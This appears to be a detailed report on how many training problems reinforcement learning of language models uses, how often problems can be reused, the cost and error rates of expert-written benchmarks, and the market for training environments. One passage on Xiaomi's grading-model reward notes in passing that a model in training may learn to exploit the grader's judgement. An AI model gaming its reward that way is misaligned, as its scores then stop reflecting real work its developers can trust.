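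Xiaomi's batches for *MiMo-V2.6* were three times as large, with 1,568 problems and about 25,000 rollouts per step. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger of its two models, but didn't disclose how many distinct tasks it used or how long the run was. A chart of interruptions covers 30 steps, which would use about 47,000 problems, counting repeats. Xiaomi released about 7,000 tasks, which it used to train a much smaller model separately in four subjects.

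| Training run | Year | Distinct problems | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 88,000 | 26,000 mathematics, 22,000 science, 17,000 programming contests, 15,000 logic, 8,000 bug fixing |
| Qwen3, reasoning stage | 2025 | 3,995 | Mathematics and coding |
| Solar Open, first phase | 2026 | About 200,000 | Science, mathematics, code and tool use |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, main stage | 2026 | Not stated | Mixed, from mathematics to office work |
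| Nemotron 3 Ultra, programming specialist | 2026 | 3,500 | Programming contests |
| MiMo-V2.6 | 2026 | Not stated | 68% coding, 13% visual design, 12% general tool use, 7% other |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B, four runs | 2026 | About 7,000 | 3,000 coding, 2,000 web design, 1,000 cybersecurity, 1,000 office work |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish comparable counts for their strongest models, so the table leaves out the runs that matter most.

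The counts also understate how many problems a model has trained on, because reinforcement learning usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written solutions. Before training its programming specialist on the final 3,500 problems, Nvidia had fine-tuned the starting model on solutions to about 95,000 mathematics problems and used another 18,000 programming problems.

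### How much repetition a model tolerates

Tan, Geng and colleagues tested reuse most directly in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025). They started with more than 50,000 mathematics problems and the Qwen2.5 family of models, which ranges from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each reuse run, they repeated a random subset of the problems until the total number of uses reached a fixed budget. With a budget of 50,000 uses, for example, a reuse factor of 25 would mean 2,000 problems used 25 times each, and a factor of 100 would mean 500 problems.

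Performance on 500 new problems was about the same for every reuse factor up to 25. At 100, the model showed clear signs of overfitting, meaning it kept adapting to its training problems at the expense of new ones. There are no reported results between 25 and 100, so the limit in this setting could be anywhere in that range.

The total number of uses mattered much more. Tan and colleagues found that a model's error rate falls roughly in line with

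error rate = c × D^(−k)

where D is the number of problem uses, c is a constant and k depends on the size of the model. Their fitted values give k of about 0.12 for the 72-billion-parameter base model and 0.05 for the 7-billion one. Doubling D therefore cuts the larger model's errors by about 8%, for example from 50% to 46%, and the smaller model's by 3.5%. A developer who has run out of new problems can still collect most of that gain by going through the old ones again.

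The result is an imperfect guide to current practice. The attempts were short, limited to 4,096 tokens, and Tan and colleagues do not say which model size they used for the reuse runs. They repeated their scaling work with Llama models, but the reuse results come only from Qwen2.5, which had memorized many public mathematics problems.

Baroian and Berger (2026), in *Prompt Replay*, show how misleading such models can be. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the same 32 problems at every step, and it did as well as or better than a copy trained on 13,000. They took this as a sign that almost any training improves this model's scores, so they discarded their tests on it and switched to other models. Tan and colleagues' result is more credible because they did find harm at a reuse factor of 100, but a test on a different model family would be more informative than another on Qwen2.5.

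In their main experiment, Baroian and Berger tested a method called Prompt Replay on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. It brings back problems that the model solves in 25 to 75% of its attempts, for fresh attempts after at least ten steps. Each problem can return up to 15 times. Returning problems can fill three-quarters of a batch, so a batch of 32 may contain as few as eight problems from the ordinary supply.

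Accuracy rose faster at first, because the model wasted fewer attempts on problems it could not solve. But it levelled off early, and ordinary training caught up. In two of the three comparisons, ordinary training ran for longer and levelled off about 2 points higher. Baroian and Berger suspect they repeated a small group of problems too often. However, they ran each version only once and cite an estimate that such results can vary by up to 2 points, so the final gap could be chance.

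This does not directly contradict the limit of 25, because Tan and colleagues cycled evenly through a random subset of problems, whereas Prompt Replay kept returning to problems of medium difficulty at short intervals. Fifteen concentrated repeats may do more harm than 25 evenly spaced ones.

Two other 2026 studies suggest that the limit is lower. Zhu and Kang stopped their mathematics training after three passes through the data, or 600 steps, because no model improved noticeably over the next 50 steps. In their database task, the training reward stopped rising at about the tenth pass. But they did not test whether new problems would have kept the scores rising, so the models may have learned all they could from this kind of training.

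*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose tools can prove that a program does what its specification says. The run went through its data 13.3 times and made about 200,000 checks. At eight attempts per problem on each pass, that suggests a set of about 1,900 problems. The model did worse on problems outside the training set than on those in it, and it showed signs of overfitting later in the run. This was one run with a model that almost never succeeded before training, so it is weak evidence about stronger models.

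Signs of overfitting can also be misleading. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that repeating a small set of written solutions worked better than using more of them, even though the model became worse at predicting the text of solutions it had not seen. The model in that study learned by imitation, seeing the same solution each time. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new attempts on every pass, which is some reason to expect repetition to do less harm, but nobody has shown that the same limit on repetition applies to both.

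Using each problem three to five times looks safe on this evidence, and 25 times is plausible for a varied set. Using each one close to 100 times is risky.

### How long 78,000 problems would last

The collection that Lu and colleagues tested with gpt-oss-120b, where 12.2% of the problems were learnable, makes a convenient example. The calculation is

- 78,000 × 0.122 ≈ 9,500 learnable problems
- 9,500 × 25 ≈ 238,000 uses
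- 238,000 ÷ 1,568 ≈ 152 steps

The last line uses MiMo-V2.6's batch size. The table repeats the calculation for smaller batches and lower reuse factors, taken from Zhu and Kang's mathematics training and the Dafny run.

| Uses per problem | Total uses | Steps of 128 problems | Steps of 512 problems | Steps of 1,568 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28,500 | 223 | 56 | 18 |
| 13 | 124,000 | 966 | 242 | 79 |
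| 25 | 238,000 | 1,859 | 465 | 152 |

The same collection could therefore last an academic team for well over a thousand steps, or a large company for fewer than twenty. Zhang and colleagues' run of 460 steps would use each learnable problem only about six times, and the 30 steps in Xiaomi's chart would use each one about five times.

The figure of 152 steps is based on one collection and one model. The batch size comes from a run that was mostly coding, so the example shows how fast a run of that size uses up problems and is not a forecast for MiMo-V2.6. The reuse limit comes from Qwen2.5 models, which are much older than gpt-oss-120b.

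The most doubtful assumption is that the same 9,500 problems stay learnable throughout, because many become too easy as the model improves. If the average problem became too easy after ten uses, the supply would last 61 steps instead of 152.

Some of the 238,000 uses would also never reach a batch, because even a learnable problem sometimes produces rollouts that are all correct or all wrong by chance. Xiaomi's software discards such groups and uses another problem instead.

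However, some of the 4,900 problems that gpt-oss-120b never solved would become solvable, and so useful for training, as the model improved. Developers can also change the mix of problems during a run. In the main phase of *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a science and mathematics model that trained for about 5,000 steps, the developers raised the difficulty whenever the average accuracy reward stayed above 0.7 for about 20 steps in a row. This keeps training useful for longer, but only if the developers have harder problems in reserve.

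Xiaomi found a way to get more out of some easy coding tasks. A grading model compares several earlier attempts at a task and writes a list of what a good solution should do. During training, it scores each new attempt from 0 to 1 for the quality of the code and for how the model worked. The reward is

reward = test result × code score × behaviour score

Suppose two attempts both pass the tests, but one scores 0.9 and 0.8 and the other scores 0.6 and 0.5. The scores multiply to give rewards of 0.72 and 0.30, so the model can still learn from a task that it always solves. However, it mostly learns to write better code, and the reward depends on another model's judgement, which the model in training may learn to exploit.

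### Does the training add skills or draw them out?

A large model may have improved so much from only 3,995 problems because it already had most of the necessary skills from its earlier training, and reinforcement learning mainly taught it to use them reliably. A few thousand varied problems might be enough for that, but teaching a model something it cannot do at all would probably take many more.

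Zhang and colleagues tested this idea on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, using their trained Qwen3 model and the base model it came from. As the base model wrote each solution, they checked at each point whether both models favoured the same next token. Where the models differed, at about 4% of positions, they used the trained model's choice instead.

| Method | Problems solved per attempt |
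|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with the word "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same start, with the base model's own favourite token where the two differ | 14.7% |
| Same start, with the trained model's favourite token where the two differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

Borrowing 4% of the tokens from the trained model recovered 90.5% of the improvement (95% confidence interval: 77% to 109%). The opening word alone recovered about a third. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", which seems to lead into a longer and more careful style of solution. The word contains no mathematics, so that part of the gain must come from skills the base model already had.

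The improvement from borrowed tokens doesn't show that the base model could already solve the problems unaided. Those tokens came from a model that had been through the training, and one early choice can change everything that follows. With them, the base model's solutions nearly doubled in length, from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200. Using the tokens to which the base model itself gave the highest probability at the same positions recovered only about half of the improvement. Power sampling, which favours whole solutions to which the base model gives high probability, produced no consistent gain on AIME. The training seems to have added the ability to choose well at a few important points.

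Results from giving both models many attempts also support the "drawing out" view. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which base models catch up with their trained versions when both get enough attempts at a problem. In their own test, the base model with borrowed tokens solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Training had made the model more accurate on a single attempt but less varied, so it missed some solutions that the base model could still find.

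But a test that allows so many attempts gives a model credit for problems it rarely solves. A model with a 1% pass rate on a problem has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raised that pass rate to 50%, the test result would barely change, even though the model would have become much more dependable on that problem.

The difference matters even more for long tasks. If a task takes 50 decisions and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, it will complete the task without a mistake 36% of the time. At 99% per decision, that rises to 61%. Training that only made existing skills more reliable could therefore let a model finish work it previously could not. This may partly explain why MiMo-V2.6's larger model improved during reinforcement learning from 58.4% to 72.6% on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks.

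Xiaomi's small model provides some evidence for both views. Supervised fine-tuning on solutions from the larger model raised its score on a cybersecurity test from 5.7% to 31.3%. Reinforcement learning on about 1,000 tasks then raised it to 47.0%. The test tasks resembled the training tasks, so the second gain might be narrow. However, in a separate run on about 1,000 office tasks, the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at the command line, rose from 37.1% to 52.8%. It seems unlikely that the model learned that much about the command line from so few office tasks. It more probably became better at using what it had already learned from imitation.

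Reinforcement learning can create new skills, as AlphaGo Zero showed, but that program had an opponent that improved along with it. Language models trained on a fixed list of problems have shown less ability to learn things they couldn't do at the start. Zhu and Han's small model, for example, made little progress on the problems it couldn't solve until they gave it hints from a stronger model's solutions, which contain information that marking answers right or wrong does not provide.

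Training runs with a few thousand problems probably work mainly by making a model's existing skills more reliable, though the distinction between improving a skill and teaching a new one is partly a matter of definition. If a model already has the skills a company wants, a modest set of problems and some repetition may be enough. Teaching it a new skill is harder, because that takes problems that exercise the skill and that the model can sometimes solve. The company is unlikely to find these among the problems it has already used.

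## Exams written by paid experts: cost, rejection and errors

Tests written by experts are the best-documented source of new hard problems. Known payments range from roughly $200 to $2,600 per problem, not counting most of the checking and a lot of unpaid work. Even so, reviewers later disputed 15% of the answers in one well-known test and found errors in 42% of the problems in another. In mathematics and physics, the strongest model of autumn 2026 solved 98% of the problems in the hardest tests that a program can mark.

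### Showing that a question is hard

Whoever commissions a question also has to check that it is hard and that its answer is right. Two groups of people did this for GPQA, a test of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts in the subject got 65% right, or 74% with an allowance for mistakes identified afterwards, while skilled people from other fields got 34%, even though they could search the web and spent over 30 minutes per question on average. Guessing would have given 25%.

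The hardest part of the test, GPQA Diamond, has only the 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. More than half of the finished questions did not meet that standard. The standard is a good way to catch wrong answers, but it also rejects any question too hard for a second expert to solve.

If three outsiders tried each of the 448 questions, the checking took them over 670 hours, or about 3.4 hours for every question in GPQA Diamond. At an assumed $50 an hour, that is $170 per Diamond question, before paying the question writers or the experts. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the test came out, slightly above the outsiders' average on the full test.

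### Prizes for 2,500 questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers over a hundred subjects, from mathematics to classical ballet. Its organizers, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, collected questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees. Contributors could submit a question only if several leading models of the time got it wrong. Reviewers then scored the questions and suggested changes, and the final set was chosen in a second round of review.

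| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Attempts to defeat the models | Over 70,000 |
| Questions that defeated them | About 13,000 |
| Questions in the public test | 2,500 |
| Questions that could win a prize | 550 |

The public test questions make up about 19% of those that reached human reviewers and under 4% of all attempts. The second figure is harder to interpret because an author may have tried several versions of one question. The organizers also kept a private set, so they accepted more than the 2,500 public questions.

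The prizes were $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. They totaled $500,000, or $200 per public question. At least 78% of the public questions won no money and earned their writers only co-authorship of the paper. If each of the 13,000 questions took two hours to write, that is 10.4 hours of work per public question. At $50 an hour, this time would be worth $520, more than twice the prize money per public question.

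Each question had one to three reviews in the first round, and each review took an estimated three to five minutes, for a total of 650 to 3,250 hours. The organizers did not expect reviewers to verify a solution that would take more than five minutes to check, so many wrong answers could get through.

After the release, the organizers invited the public to report errors, looked for questions that a model could answer by searching the web, and had students solve a sample in full. They also ran two expert audits of 200 questions each, in which the question writers could respond to objections. They revised or removed questions after the first audit and used the second to estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. A sample of 200 gives a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so the number of disputed answers is probably between 260 and 510.

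In biology, chemistry and health, where outsiders had raised concerns, about 18% of answers were disputed. The figure rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count an answer as disputed. Phan and colleagues argue that one reviewer is not enough, because one expert may know of a decades-old paper that settles the question and another may not. They also say that some answers come from a contributor's own experiments, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. These are reasonable defences of an exam, but they help less with training, where a model gets no reward for a different but defensible answer.

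The selection method probably increased the error rate. A model seldom matches a wrong answer key, so a filter that keeps only the questions models fail will keep nearly every question with a wrong key. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys, those questions would make up 16% of the 13,000 that reached reviewers.

### FrontierMath and its corrections

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours to solve, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The first 300 problems, called Tiers 1 to 3, range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. Professors and postdocs then wrote 50 harder problems, called Tier 4, as short research projects. OpenAI funded the work.

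The best public evidence about pay is indirect. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, flying buttress, found two Epoch AI job adverts that seemed to be for this project. They offered $300 to $1,000 per problem, $2,000 a month for full-time contributors and $200,000 a year for a project lead. The table applies those rates to the original 300 problems. More than 60 mathematicians took part in the project. The low estimate assumes nobody received monthly pay, and the high one assumes 60 people received it for three months.

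| Item | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Fees for 300 problems | $90,000 | $300,000 |
| Monthly pay | $0 | $360,000 |
| Project lead for seven months | $117,000 | $117,000 |
| Total | $207,000 | $777,000 |
| Cost per problem | $690 | $2,590 |

The commenter estimated that a planned set of about 1,000 problems would cost $400,000 to $2 million. If Epoch AI spent that much and got only 300 problems, each cost between $1,300 and $6,700. Neither calculation includes Tier 4 or the later corrections.

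At one point, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of FrontierMath problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious, according to its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the flagged problems, and in June Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4 alone, it corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems.

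About 57% of the first 300 problems had no known errors when Epoch AI accepted them. Dividing the total spending by the number of error-free problems gives a cost of $1,200 to $4,500 each, not including the work of finding the errors. Most of the other problems could be repaired.

### How long the tests stayed hard

When FrontierMath came out in late 2024, every leading model solved less than 2% of its problems, according to a summary on downes.ca. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that the best score had reached just under 25% by September 2025. GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 Tier 4 problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

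| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.0%, o1 | 64.7%, Claude Mythos Preview with tools, April 2026 |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1 to 3 | Under 2%, all models tested | 87%, Claude Fable 5, mid-2026 |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | 13%, GPT-5 Pro | 98%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

The later score for Humanity's Last Exam comes from the tracking site AI Stats, which lists nearly the same result, 64.5%, for two newer Anthropic models in June. Disputed answers may hold scores down. If a model cannot get credit on the 15.4% of questions where experts disagree with the answer key, it can score at most about 85%.

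The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports the 87%, and 88% for the same model on Tier 4. The 98% is from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems that remain in Tier 4. OpenAI has the solutions to more than half of the original Tier 4 problems, but a model must also solve nearly all of the others to score that high.

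Some of the rise in scores came from correcting errors in the test. In May 2026 a system described in *AI co-mathematician* (2026) set a record on the old Tier 4 by solving 23 of 48 problems, or 48%. If each of the errors found later made the grading program reject the right answer, even a perfect solver would have scored only about 62%. On the corrected version, GPT-5.5 reached about 75%. The models still improved greatly, since correcting 19 problems can't explain the whole rise from 13% to 98%.

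### When the model is more reliable than the answer key

For *TheoPhysEval*, a physics test for the models of autumn 2026, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for the hardest problems they could devise in their own areas. Each problem had to be related to current research and have a known answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and not available anywhere. Those conditions ruled out results that the specialists planned to publish soon, so most took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough to need a new answer.

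One problem, for example, moves a black-hole calculation from five dimensions to four. One of the original paper's co-authors needed about a day to adapt it. Few other experts could have done it without AI, and those few would have needed several days. Chandra and colleagues had each problem end in specific numbers so that a program could mark it without having to check whether two long formulas were equivalent.

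They collected 50 problems. With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 at an average cost of $2.33 each, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46. Without it, both solved 46. Astra's score was lower at first, but when the specialists checked its apparent mistakes, they found subtle errors in several of their own solutions. Astra's answers matched the corrected solutions in every such case.

Astra attempted each problem only once in each setting, so some might still be learnable, though probably not many. If its true pass rate had been 90% on every problem, it would have had about a 3% chance of getting at least 49 right.

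With web access, Astra failed only one of the 50 problems, and no other model solved that one either. The task was to find an equation that produces a given curve. The problem's author had started with the equation, which is hard to recover from the curve. According to Chandra and colleagues, the intended solution also involves some play on the wording. Keeping only the problems that Astra fails would therefore have left a single, arguably unfair problem.

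A simple model shows how quickly this kind of selection stops working. Let e be the share of new problems with a wrong answer key, and let a be the share of sound problems that the AI model solves. If the model never matches a wrong key, the share of problems that it appears to fail is

apparent failures = e + (1 − e)(1 − a)

The table assumes that experts write 1,000 problems and that 5% have wrong keys.

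| Sound problems the model solves | Apparent failures | Failures with a wrong key | Sound problems it fails | Problems written for each sound one it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 525 | 50 (10%) | 475 | 2 |
| 90% | 145 | 50 (34%) | 95 | 11 |
| 98% | 69 | 50 (72%) | 19 | 53 |

At $1,000 per problem written, the cost of each sound problem that the model fails rises from about $2,100 to $53,000. Most of the apparent failures in the last row are the author's mistakes, so someone at least as good as the model at these problems also has to sort through them. The assumed 5% error rate is optimistic, judging by FrontierMath. The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because learnable problems are also useful for training.

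Errors in existing tests are much easier to find with a strong model. When models solved few FrontierMath problems, Epoch AI could learn little from an answer that didn't match the key. Once models solved most of the problems, each mismatch was worth investigating. Checking costs a few dollars per problem, so a model can check an entire test for less than the price of one new question.

An expert's main advantage over a model used to be specialization. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition on part of FrontierMath in which teams of mathematicians solved 19% of the problems on average, and at least one team solved 35%. An author could therefore write problems that most other mathematicians could not solve in the time allowed by drawing on a field they did not know. That works less well against a model trained on a wide range of text from every field.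 Astra gave 46 correct answers without the web, which suggests that it remembers a great deal of the physics literature.

Requiring a numerical answer is another obstacle. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that creative problems of this kind are surprisingly hard to come up with, based on its author's experience helping to select them for contests. Much of the creativity in mathematics goes into proofs instead.

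Each expert tends to supply only a few problems. TheoPhysEval has 50 problems from 32 contributors, and Humanity's Last Exam has about 2.5 public questions per contributor. Benchmarks in Leipzig, a similar test mentioned in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), has 100 questions from 49 mathematicians. FrontierMath, which paid its authors, got about five problems from each. At these rates, writing 10,000 new problems would take about 2,000 to 6,000 experts. Many experts would surely write more if it were their main job, although they might run out of good ideas.

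### Proofs that people have to read

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, does not require answers that a program can mark. Each round has ten problems from the contributors' research, which they had solved without publishing the proofs. Producing even ten such problems takes substantial human effort, according to *First Proof* (2026), the paper on the informal first round in February.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, in which each problem was meant to need an unusual idea and have a proof of at most eight pages. Contributors could discuss their problems with an AI system only if its provider kept no data. Another expert refereed each human solution. In late April, the contributors tried several leading models on the candidates for up to 30 minutes each, and the organizers dropped two problems that followed easily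 from published results. The models solved none of the final ten.

About a month later, four AI systems given up to 24 hours together solved seven of the ten problems, counting solutions that were essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Three of the systems solved one problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for a similar case. Stronger systems with more time could therefore solve some problems within weeks of good models failing them in a short test.

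Marking took a lot of work. Thirty experts assessed 39 AI-written solutions, and each solution had two or three referees, for a total of between 78 and 117 reports. The referees often found that a solution explained routine steps in detail but skipped over the hardest one, sometimes by citing a paper that did not contain the claimed result. Such mistakes are easy to miss without reading carefully.

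The third round, in October 2026, allowed proofs of up to 12 pages. Of the five systems tested, ProofCouncil solved nine problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). ProofCouncil is an academic system that coordinates calls to existing models. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege declined to submit answers to five of the problems. The scores are not directly comparable with those from the second round because both the problems and the marking scheme changed.

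This kind of marking is far too slow for reinforcement learning. One training step for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra used 8,192 rollouts. With two referees per solution, that step would need more than 16,000 reports.

### Problems nobody has solved

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of problems that no one had solved when they were chosen. It therefore has no answer key that could contain errors, and authors do not need to be able to solve the problems they write. They still need a way to recognize a solution, so Epoch AI accepts only problems whose solutions a program can check.

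One problem in the pilot version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, was to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have the symmetry known as the Mathieu group M23. A computer can quickly test a proposed polynomial, but no known method, including a large search, could produce one. A team of mathematicians working with AI found one in August 2026. Other problems ask for a construction that works for every whole number. No program can test infinitely many cases, so the verifier tries the proposed method on large numbers for which no construction is known. Passing this test is strong evidence that the method works in general, but it doesn't prove it.

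The contributor has to supply a precise statement of the problem, an account of its history and significance, and a documented verifier with test cases. According to a call for contributions on the mathematics site 3Blue1Brown, pay depends on how much work this takes, which usually depends mainly on the complexity of the verifier. Epoch AI tests the verifiers on easier versions of the problems that have known solutions.

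In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers would not recognize correct solutions reliably enough. In September it removed another because it was no longer confident that the problem had a solution small enough for the verifier to check. In *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI estimates that very likely at least 10% and probably less than 40% of the remaining problems have no solution, which would be 5 to 20 of the 50 problems it had at the end of July.

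The need for a verifier also restricts the subject matter. Most of the problems ask for a concrete object or an algorithm, and they lean towards combinatorics and number theory. A program can confirm that an object has the required properties, but it usually cannot confirm that no such object exists, so many important questions in mathematics cannot be included.

Open problems also make poor training material, because a model that solves them only rarely learns little from them. At a pass rate of one in a thousand, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing a solution. Once someone solves a problem, Epoch AI retires it to avoid contamination.

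## What AI companies pay for new training problems

In early 2026, AI companies usually paid between $200 and $2,000 for a new training task, about the same as the known payments for exam questions. At those prices, the $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending in a year would buy at most 500,000 to 5 million tasks. That is far more than the number of public problems that are still hard for a strong model, but getting that many good tasks is difficult at any price. Few companies disclose what they pay, so the evidence comes mainly from interviews, press reports and sellers who benefit from high estimates.

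### What the buyer gets

In this market, a task is a prompt plus the verifier that marks the result. Many tasks also need an environment, which is the simulated software the model works in. In an example from Barber and Denain, the environment is a copy of Airbnb. The model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates, and a program checks its answer. In a copy of Excel, the task might be to build a table of revenue by region, and the verifier would compare that table with a reference solution.

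*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) puts the price of a website replica at about $20,000. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. A single copy can support hundreds of tasks. If it supports 200, it adds $100 to the cost of each task at the lower price and $1,500 at the higher one. Coding tasks more often have their own individual environments, because it costs relatively little to set up a software project as it stood on a given date.

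Interviewees expected the fastest growth in office work, where a task can need a lot of material. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, has 50 environments containing 1,789 files, or about 36 each. In one example, a client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly found that either date would qualify her for a tax break, but it did not warn her that she would lose the break if the sale was delayed past August 2027. A verifier that checked only the answer to her question would have passed this work. To catch the omission, an expert has to think of the warning in advance and put it in the marking criteria.

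Some sellers build problems from the records of real companies. According to Shao (2026), in *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue*, the Paris firm OOAK pays $50,000 to $1 million per deal for emails, chats and project files. It removes personal details and reconstructs the work as an environment. The records often include outcomes that a verifier can check, such as whether an order reached the warehouse. OOAK's chief executive, Pierre-Louis Vouteau, began thinking about such records after his previous company sold OpenAI mathematics problems with answers.

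Mathematics problems are the easiest to produce, since most need no environment. They may also be a shrinking part of the market. One interviewee told Barber and Denain that "math might be shrinking", and the founder of an environment company said that mathematics tasks improve a model's other abilities less than some alternatives do. These are two people's opinions, given without figures.

### Who buys and who sells

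The biggest known buyers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and is often a new company's first customer. They suggest that it wants many competing suppliers to push prices down. They think OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more, while Google's research teams each do their own buying. Chinese companies also buy from American suppliers. Forbes estimates that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms, though this covers much more than training environments (EconoTimes, *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, 2026).

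Scale AI used to be one of the largest sellers, with revenue of over $1.4 billion in 2024. After Meta absorbed most of the company, several other AI developers largely stopped buying from it, because Meta could have learned from their orders what they were working on. Mercor and Surge AI have since taken much of the business.

Among the sellers, Mercor and Handshake started in recruitment and Scale AI in crowd work, according to a Scale AI researcher in *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*, an interview on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. Turing, another older data supplier, also sells copies of websites. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 newer companies that sell environments, most with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers.

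Mercor is the best-documented seller. Its chief executive says its network includes more than five million experts (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). This year it bought Deeptune, whose staff had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than a year earlier, according to a financial document that The Information obtained (summarized in 茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). About 91% of that revenue came from companies that develop AI models. Investors have put large sums into smaller sellers, including Snorkel AI, which raised $350 million in September (Snorkel AI, 2026).

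| Seller | Latest public figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $2 billion a year at June's pace | 茄子 |
| Mercor | $20 billion valuation, November | Foody |
| Surge AI | Close to $1 billion a year, January estimate | Kourabi and Patel |
| Snorkel AI | $3.5 billion valuation, September | Snorkel AI |
| AfterQuery | $3.2 billion valuation, September, up from $300 million in April | 钛媒体 |
| OOAK | $100 million a year at the pace of two recent months | Shao |

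The yearly figures for Mercor and OOAK are projections from one or two months of sales. Doubling Mercor's first-half revenue gives only $1.2 billion a year. The company was growing fast, so the higher projection may prove right, but customers can leave quickly. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Meta stopped working with Mercor after a security breach in March.

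Some people also talk of a bubble among companies that license business records for AI training. Shao points out that a developer may need to buy fewer examples if its model can apply what it learns from one task to similar work.

Vendors' sales also leave out the tasks that AI companies make themselves. OpenAI is building its own team to reduce its dependence on Surge, Mercor and Handshake, and xAI has hired its own tutors since it began. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing". An AI company that makes its own tasks avoids paying the vendor's margin and doesn't have to reveal what it is training for.

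### Prices and contracts

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task. A few especially complex software tasks cost $20,000. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures per quarter, and one researcher had seen deals of $300,000 to $500,000. At $1,000 per task, a $400,000 contract would buy 400 tasks, fewer than Xiaomi used in a single training step for MiMo-V2.6.

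Two founders independently said that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones, probably because a supplier can sell a non-exclusive task more than once. If it expects to find five customers at $1,000 each, it has little reason to accept less than $5,000 from one. At those prices, $1 million would buy 200 exclusive tasks or 1,000 non-exclusive ones. The buyer of an exclusive task pays extra for secrecy and an advantage over competitors, and the task itself may be no better.

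### What the experts earn

Advertised pay varies widely. Recruiters have offered up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed-matter physicists and $120 for software engineers, according to Bloomberg figures in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

Typical rates are much lower. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job site AITraining.jobs, gives a median advertised rate of $90 an hour on 4 December 2026 for mathematics and science roles open to US residents. The median for this work was $114 at AfterQuery and $37 at Invisible, another platform. The site's *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) gives a median of $60 for coding roles worldwide. AITraining.jobs earns commission on some sign-ups, and advertised rates do not show how many hours of work are available.

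Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times story published in The Star. This averages about $133 per person per day, or an hour and a half at $90 an hour. Most of the contractors are probably part-time or between projects.

The pay rates also suggest roughly how much work goes into a task. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. If other suppliers do the same and pay $90 an hour, the price of a $200 task covers about an hour and a half of expert time, including any paid checking. A $2,000 price covers 15 hours, and a $20,000 price covers 148 hours, or nearly four working weeks. The cheapest tasks therefore leave little time for a second expert to check the first one's work.

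### Do cheap tasks waste computing?

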